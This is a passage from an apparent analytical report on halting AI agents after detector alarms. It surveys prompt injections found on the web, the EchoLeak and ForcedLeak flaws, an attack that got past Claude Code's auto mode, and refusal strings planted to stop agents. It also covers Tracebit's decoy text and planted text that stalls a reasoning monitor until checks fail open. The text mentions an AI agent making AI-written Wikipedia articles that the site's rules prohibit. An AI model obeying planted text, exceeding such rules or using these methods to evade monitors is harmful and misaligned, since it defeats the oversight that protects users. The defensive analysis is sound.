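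This example uses a q of 3%, from the calculation for Operator's monitor. For m, it assumes that an agent under attack would make three more attempts and that the detector would miss each with a probability of 5.7%, auto mode's miss rate on synthetic data thefts. If the attempts are independent, m is 16%. The example also assumes that a halt takes 20 minutes longer than a denial. The costs of the two harmful actions below are invented.

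| | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent might still do | Overwrite a file that has a saved earlier version | Email a confidential customer list to an outsider |
| Cost of the harm (D) | 5 minutes | 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours |
| Expected harm if the agent continues (q × m × D) | About 1 second | About 29 minutes |
| Extra cost of a halt (H) | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
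| Cheaper response | Return a denial | Halt |

The result for the irreversible action depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only one screen in 100,000 contained an attack, q would be about 0.3% and the expected harm would fall to about three minutes, so a denial would lose less time than a halt. For the reversible action, a denial loses less time even if every alarm is real.

The relevant harm is whatever the agent could still do, which may be much worse than the call the software has just blocked. An agent that has tried to overwrite a file may also be able to send email. OpenAI describes an attack, found by its own automated tester, in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. If the software could withdraw only the email tool, it would reduce D and let the agent keep working with its other tools.

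A second alarm can change the decision. Suppose Operator's monitor flagged two screens in a row, its errors on the two were independent, and an attack would appear on both. The chance that the alarms were real would rise from 3% to about 90%. The expected harm from the irreversible action would then be more than 14 hours, and halting would clearly do less harm.

Two alarms about the same page or command may amount to only one piece of evidence. A harmless page that triggers the monitor once will probably trigger it again in the next screenshot. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent retried blocked commands for restarting services, which added to the false alarm count. A system that halts after repeated alarms should therefore give less weight to repeat alarms about the same page or command.

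## Field reports: attacks in the wild and halts triggered on purpose

Whether halting an agent is worthwhile depends heavily on how common attacks are, which OpenAI's figures for Operator did not include. Two groups have since searched the public web for planted instructions. Researchers have also found serious flaws in products that companies were already using, and some people have learned to trigger halts on purpose.

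### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion web pages. Google first searched for phrases typical of injections, then used its Gemini model to check whether each match seemed out of place on its page, and finally had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from articles or research papers about prompt injection. A content detector that reacts to such phrases would also raise false alarms whenever an agent reads about security.

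The injections that remained were mostly unsophisticated. Some were pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone, while others promoted a business or asked AI agents to stay away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some tried to delete the user's files, but Google thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 injections to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

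In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Only 43% of the phrases their software matched were injections. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows what these injections were for, and some had more than one purpose.

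| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

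If an agent visited pages at random and its detector had the same error rates as Operator's monitor, only about one alarm in 420 would be real, even if every prank counted as an attack.

### What a count of planted text leaves out

Planted text does harm only if an agent reads it, obeys it and has a tool that can do damage. Finding the text in an archive does not show that any of these conditions was met. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey such text by asking 13 of them to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers.

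The models had no tools and could only write a summary, so the 1.6% does not measure how often attacks on agents succeed. About an eighth of the runs ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

The counts could also understate the danger. Both searches looked for known phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents. More importantly, the archive doesn't include private emails or customer records, where attackers could have planted text in the two best-documented cases.

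### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's own data. A single email could make Copilot leak confidential information without the user clicking on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its patch in May and that Aim Labs published its findings in June under the name EchoLeak.

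*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that evaded Microsoft's classifier for injections. The attack also got past later checks on the links in Copilot's answer and on the outside addresses from which the answer could load content.

The data left the company when software automatically loaded something the answer referred to, so a halt would have had to come before the answer appeared on the user's screen. A detector that reviews only tool calls might have had nothing to review, since the model just had to write an answer.

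ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform, closely resembles the running example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes how Noma Security planted instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce stored the text with other customer data, and the agent followed the instructions later, when an employee used it for ordinary work.

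According to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025), Agentforce used a list of approved outside addresses as its check. Such a list can block unapproved destinations, but it can't determine whether the data should be sent to an approved one. The software enforced the list correctly, but one approved domain had expired, so an attacker could have registered it and received the data.

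As with EchoLeak, a halt would have had very little time to work once the agent had read the planted text. But the text could have sat in the database for days before that, and a content detector could have scanned it then without delaying anyone.

By 8 September 2025, Salesforce had restricted where Agentforce could send data and had re-secured the expired domain. This fix did not depend on recognising planted text. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the company also advised customers to check existing records for unusual submissions. Researchers discovered both flaws, so neither case shows how often criminals succeed with such attacks.

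### Auto mode in August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users on 14 August 2026, and said in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. In July, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said publicly that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The August announcement cited Trajectory Labs' test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. According to Anthropic, the testers had optimised those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The result therefore shows how auto mode performed against fixed attacks developed for a different model.

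On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code to run harmful code despite auto mode in three or four of every five runs. Crosley explains in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each version of the attack had only five runs, and three successes in five are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

In a few runs, the agent detected the harmful program and tried to terminate it, but auto mode denied the command. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, concludes that the safety mechanism can become part of the failure. But the same kind of command can be destructive in other circumstances. Inside Anthropic, auto mode once stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of software running in a data centre). The evidence that a program is harmful may be in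 a tool's output, which auto mode's classifier doesn't receive, at least in requests that Claude Code itself sends.

Ending the agent's run might not have helped either, because a program the agent has started can keep running without it. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container or another sandbox, with restricted network access and no stored credentials. The operator can then shut down the container, which stops the agent and anything it has started there.

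Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed instructions from the website. The demonstration shows that an attacker can cause harm by a route the injection test didn't cover, so it doesn't contradict the 0% result.

### Text that stops an agent

Some website owners plant text to make AI systems stop. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,181 injections that tell the model to terminate with an error, on only five hosts. Google found a site that tries to send AI agents to a page that never finishes loading.

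A model may ignore such an instruction, but if a detector flags it and halts the agent, the site's owner gets the same result as if the model had obeyed. Anyone who can plant text that trips a detector can stop the agents that read it, without getting past any safeguard.

The simplest trigger was a string of characters that Anthropic had published so that developers could test how their software handles a refusal. The string made Claude models stop responding. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that it also worked when it arrived in a document, a tool's output or another user's message. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, every later request failed too, until someone removed it. By May 2026, Anthropic had changed its systems so that the string no longer had this effect.

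Before then, in March 2026, Wikipedia volunteers noticed that an account called TomWikiAssist was creating AI-written articles, which Wikipedia's rules prohibit. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an editor responded by using the string against the AI agent behind the account.

*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), the agent's own account, states that the string was on the agent's talk page and ended every scheduled run that fetched the page. The runs stopped without an error message, so they looked like any other crash, and finding the cause took twelve hours. Gizmodo reports that the string didn't work. Both accounts could be true if the string stopped only the scheduled runs, since the agent could still complain about it afterwards.

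If an agent's job is to inspect something, an attacker may only need to stop it. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment of a document that contains a trigger. The trigger ends the run before the checks begin, and the record can look like a normal completion unless the software treats the stop as an error.

Malware developers have also tried to halt AI scanners with ordinary text. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reports on spyware containing text about nuclear and biological weapons, which could make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. JFrog explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that such text only has to make the model stop reading, and doesn't need to convince it that the file is safe. Scanning methods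 that don't use a language model still work on these files.

### Tracebit's experiment

Tracebit, a security company, has measured how well planted text can stop an agent. It sells canaries, which are decoys such as fake credentials that raise an alert when someone reads them. An alert may come too late to stop an AI attacker. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in an earlier Tracebit test, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the canaries gave defenders a head start of only about eight minutes.

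For *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit told agents running on five models to attack an imitation of a corporate cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. In some runs, the account also contained a decoy secret with a short text designed to trigger the model's safeguards. The table covers 152 runs.

| Result of the attack | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
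| Completed any attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had only about 15 runs per condition, so the true success rate with the decoy could still be as high as about 20%.

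The comparison also can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy, because the runs without the text had no decoy. Tracebit had previously found that warning an agent about possible deception made the worst outcomes less likely, so the decoy may have had some effect. Runs with a decoy containing harmless text would have settled this. The text probably accounts for most of the difference, since Tracebit had selected it for its ability to trigger refusals.

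In this experiment, the halt protected the victim because the agent was the attacker. The safeguards were those of the models and their providers, and they did not check for prompt injection. Even so, the results show that someone who controls a small part of what an agent reads can often end its run.

Most text that stops a model in a short conversation fails once the agent's prompt contains tens of thousands of tokens, and Tracebit discarded most of its candidates. The company didn't test models without built-in safeguards, and this kind of text may not stop them.

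Tracebit recognises that the text could also stop a company's own agents. It suggests choosing text that affects models the company doesn't use, and putting it where only an agent searching through everything is likely to find it. An attacker who wanted to stop the company's agents could instead target the model the company uses and plant the text in records its agents read every day.

### False alarms and delays as attacks

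Researchers have deliberately caused false alarms in controlled tests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that about 30 characters of seemingly harmless text could make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker in that test could inspect the safeguard's parameters, as can anyone who downloads Llama Guard 3. The attacker could also insert text into the template for the user's prompts, which someone who can only edit a web page can't do.

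An attacker can also keep a detector from answering in time. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model detectors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Planted text made the reasoning much longer. In a test with a web agent and ten shopping tasks, the average check took 1.3 seconds on clean pages and 35 seconds on pages with planted text. The researchers then added a 30-second limit and tried both ways of handling a late answer.

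| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pages | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Planted text, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| Planted text, late answer means "allow" | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Planted text, late answer means "block" | 3 of 10 | 34 |

The differences in completion may be due to chance, since there were only ten tasks. More seriously, when the system failed open, the agent entered payment details and submitted a transaction without review. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. An attacker can therefore bypass the check in a system that fails open, or stop the agent in one that fails closed. Copilot Studio fails open by default after one second, so even a short delay could be enough to bypass its check.

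When several agents share a detector, a slow check on one agent delays the others. In one test, a single check took more than 12 minutes, and agents doing harmless work waited about two minutes for their own checks. Using a more capable model as the detector did not solve the problem, because such models followed the planted text more faithfully and reasoned for even longer.

Some designs are harder to stall. Small text classifiers return a score without writing out reasoning that planted text could prolong. Auto mode's classifier is also less exposed when it doesn't receive tool outputs, although an attacker might still influence the tool calls it receives.

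### Isolating the flagged item

Suppose the agent in the running example has to email 500 customers in order, and someone has planted text in one record that always trips the detector. If the software restarts the run from the beginning after each halt, the agent will stop at the same record every time, and the customers after it will never get their email. If the record is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, that is about half of the customers on average.

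Frichette and Olejnik recommend ways to keep one item from causing a lasting outage. Applied to this example, they lead to the following procedure:

1. Log the cause: the software records that a detector stopped the run and which record it was reading, so that nobody mistakes the halt for a crash.
2. Isolate the record: later runs skip it.
3. Clear the history: the software discards the conversation that contains the planted text, including any saved copy.
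4. Resume: a new run continues with the remaining customers.
5. Mark the record as unfinished: a person, or a program that doesn't use a language model, deals with it separately.
6. Watch for repeats: if several flagged records come from the same web form, the company closes the form and keeps the agent running.

Software can remove a known trigger before the model reads it. TomWikiAssist's operator did this by replacing the test string with a harmless placeholder. Such a filter doesn't help against new text, and Tracebit's experiment shows that attackers don't need a reserved string.

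Attackers can exploit isolation too. A supplier who wanted to avoid a fraud check could put trigger text in their own invoice. That would work if the software skipped the check and paid the invoice, so the payment has to wait until someone has completed the check. An attacker could also plant such text in another customer's record to cut that customer off, and a long wait would then help the attacker.

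Isolating the record is enough only if the detector flags it before the agent reads it. If an action detector raises the alarm, the software has to end that run and check what the agent has already done before starting a clean run.
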